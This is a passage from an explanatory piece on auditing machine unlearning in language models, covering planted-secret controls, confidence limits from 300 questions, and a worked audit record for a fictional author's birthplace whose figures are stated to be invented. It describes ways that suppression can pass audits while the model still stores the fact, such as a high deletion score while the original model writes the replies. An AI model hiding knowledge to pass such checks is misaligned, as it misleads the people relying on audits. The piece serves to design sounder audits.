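Before unlearning, the ordinary secret could be recovered 92% of the time from Pythia and 83% of the time from Qwen, so the methods did work on the text they targeted. The other secret survived because the documents containing the phrase were still in the retain set, which the training preserved. A newspaper interview that mentions Bergen would have the same effect if the developer overlooked it.

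Che and colleagues compared several audits on all their planted cases, and every audit missed at least one. Loss-based tests missed most of the short secrets behind the special phrase, and a test that had the model complete the original document missed all of them. Another test, which needs more compute because it trains comparison models, did no better than chance when a lookup outside the model supplied the secret. The opposite error also occurred when a loss-based test flagged one type of secret perfectly, even though a list of sixteen guesses recovered it in only 1 of 16 trials.

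In these cases, someone who controls the training or the product wants to defeat the audit, so the cases don't show how often ordinary models leak in this way. They are useful as controls, because an auditor who claims to detect a kind of hiding should first detect a planted example of it. No collection of planted examples covers every way of hiding a fact, since no fixed set of black-box questions can certify removal.

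### Why retraining doesn't convince an outsider

The retrained reference is a good control for the developer, who knows what data it was trained on. But if the developer told Orvik that it had retrained the model without her birthplace, she could not confirm this from the model.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that two datasets that share no examples can produce the same weights, to within floating-point precision. No one can therefore prove from the weights alone which data produced them. The paper concludes that a developer needs to use a procedure that removes the data's effect and give auditable evidence that it did so correctly.

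That evidence is hard to provide. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) describes problems with two kinds. A developer could publish a record of the training steps, but earlier work showed how to forge such a record by reordering the data. An outsider could run a membership test, but these tests give weak signals on language models, and it is often unclear what score a model trained without the data should get. BookMIA's result is an example of the second problem.

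Tiwary and colleagues propose that the developer compute the evidence from the original and unlearned models. The developer measures how much the log-probability of each answer fell, then calculates how well this drop separates the forget set from the retain set. They tested eleven methods, and none did well on all four of their criteria, which were this separation, forgetting, retention and how hard it is to tell from the model which records were removed. They then trained models to increase the separation directly, which raised the AUC from 0.623 to 1.000 for gradient ascent on 20 TOFU authors.

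That score is weak evidence of deletion, because a model that avoids only the tested wording could also score 1.000. In the full system that Tiwary and colleagues describe, the original model, which knows the fact, still writes the replies, and the unlearned model helps decide which drafts to reject.

Orvik would also have to trust the developer's figures. An independent auditor who chose the questions, supervised the retraining and had access to both models could give her better evidence, although she would then have to trust the auditor.

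### What do 300 questions without a leak show?

If a model leaks the fact on a share $p$ of questions, the chance of seeing no leaks in 300 independent questions is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099 .$$

If the auditor finds no leaks, the leak rate could still be almost 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of questions gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. If the auditor finds one leak, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

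The calculation assumes that the auditor drew the questions independently from the kind of question the result is about. If the 300 questions are ten rewordings each of 30 questions, and the rewordings of a question always leak together, there are only 30 independent observations and the limit is 9.5%. Yang and Yeung report both limits for a result in which a selection rule never chose a suppression method in 45 cases. The limit is 6.4% if the cases are independent, but 28.3% if each of the nine models counts as one case.

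Missed leaks also raise the limit. If the scorer catches only 80% of planted leaks, the limit of 0.99% becomes about 1.2%. Even when the leak rate is low, someone who keeps asking can still get a leak, and leak@k measures this effect for repeated replies.

For a fact that people can guess, zero leaks may be a bad sign. Suppose the reference answers "Bergen" to 4% of the questions. A model that behaved the same way would give that answer about 12 times in 300 questions, and the chance that it would never do so is about five in a million. A model that never answers "Bergen" in those 300 questions has probably learned to avoid the city.

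The limit applies only to the kind of question the auditor asked. Three hundred plain English questions give no limit for questions in Norwegian or for the special phrase in the experiment by Che and colleagues. To get a limit near 1% for each of six kinds of question, the auditor needs about 300 independent questions of each kind.

### A complete audit record for Lena Orvik

Suppose the developer added Orvik's biography and the interview to the model in a fine-tuning run, so repeating the run without them is practical. The figures in this record are invented, but a real record could have the same parts.

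The record begins with the scope:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Remove Orvik's birthplace, but keep her country, her profession and her debut |
| What counts as a leak | Any reply that names Bergen as her birthplace or lets a reader identify it, such as the clue about Grieg |
| Forget set | The sentence in the biography and every passage in the interview that states or implies the city |
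| Tested | One saved version of the model, with the chat product's sampling settings |
| Not tested | The product's search index, cached replies and older copies of the model |

The last row limits the scope of the claim. Xu and colleagues distinguish claims about a model from claims about a whole system, where a search index or a stored conversation can bring the fact back. If Orvik asked the developer to remove her birthplace from the product, an audit that leaves out the index gives only a partial result and doesn't count as a pass.

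The developer then runs the controls:

| Control | Required verdict |
|---|---|
| Original model | Fails the generation and extraction tests |
| Three retrained references, each compared with the other two | Pass every test |
| Original model with an add-on that makes it refuse to give birthplaces | Fails the retraining test |
| Original model with an add-on that lets it give her birthplace only in Norwegian | Fails the questions in Norwegian |

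The add-ons are small sets of extra weights. Switching them off restores the original model exactly, so the auditor can be sure the fact is still there. If a control gets the wrong verdict, the auditor repairs the test and tries it again on fresh questions before judging the unlearned model.

The auditor must also fix the thresholds in advance. Yang and Yeung kept one set of questions sealed until the final test and plan to publish its cryptographic hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the questions. The developer could publish a hash of the questions and thresholds before testing starts.

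| Test | Threshold, with 95% confidence where it is a limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour audit, 800 facts | Net loss below 3 percentage points, and the model still knows her profession and debut | 20 facts lost and 14 gained, so a net loss of at most 2.0 points; both facts survive |
| Generation audit, 300 plain questions | At most 3 points more leaks than the reference | 5 leaks, compared with 6 for the reference, so at most 1.5 points more |
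| Extraction by questions, 300 of each of six kinds | The same, for each kind separately | All six kinds pass |
| Extraction by retraining, 200 held-out birthplaces | Accuracy at most 10 points above the reference | 58%, compared with 12% for the reference |

The neighbour result comes from the paired comparison of lost and gained answers. For the retraining test, the developer took a test copy of the model and unlearned Orvik's birthplace along with those of 400 other novelists. The developer then retrained the copy on half of the 400 and tested it on the other half. The original model scored 71% after the same retraining, so the copy recovered 78% of the original's advantage over the reference.

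This model passes every test except the last. The developer can tell Orvik that people who ask the chat model the tested kinds of question should learn little more about her birthplace than they would from a model never trained on it, but not that the fact is gone. Although the retraining result concerns other novelists, it suggests that the method mostly hides birthplaces, so releasing the weights would risk exposing hers.

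Other patterns of results would support different claims:

| Neighbours | Plain questions | Other questions | Retraining and probes | What the developer may claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | None of the tests found more of the fact than a model without it would show, and neighbouring facts survived within the stated limit |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | The model withholds the fact under the tested kinds of question but probably still stores it |
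| Pass | Pass | Pass | Not run | The model withholds the fact under the tested kinds of question; there is no evidence about people who have the weights |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | Any | The model no longer answers the plain question, but other questions recover the fact |
| Any | Fail | Any | Any | The model has not unlearned the fact |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | The tests did not find the fact, but the method also damaged knowledge that it should have kept |

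Xu and colleagues treat a claim with a missing test as unsupported rather than disproved. They also recommend repeating the checks after the system changes. If the developer fine-tunes the model on new newspaper articles, one of them may mention where Orvik was born, and the old record would not cover the new model.
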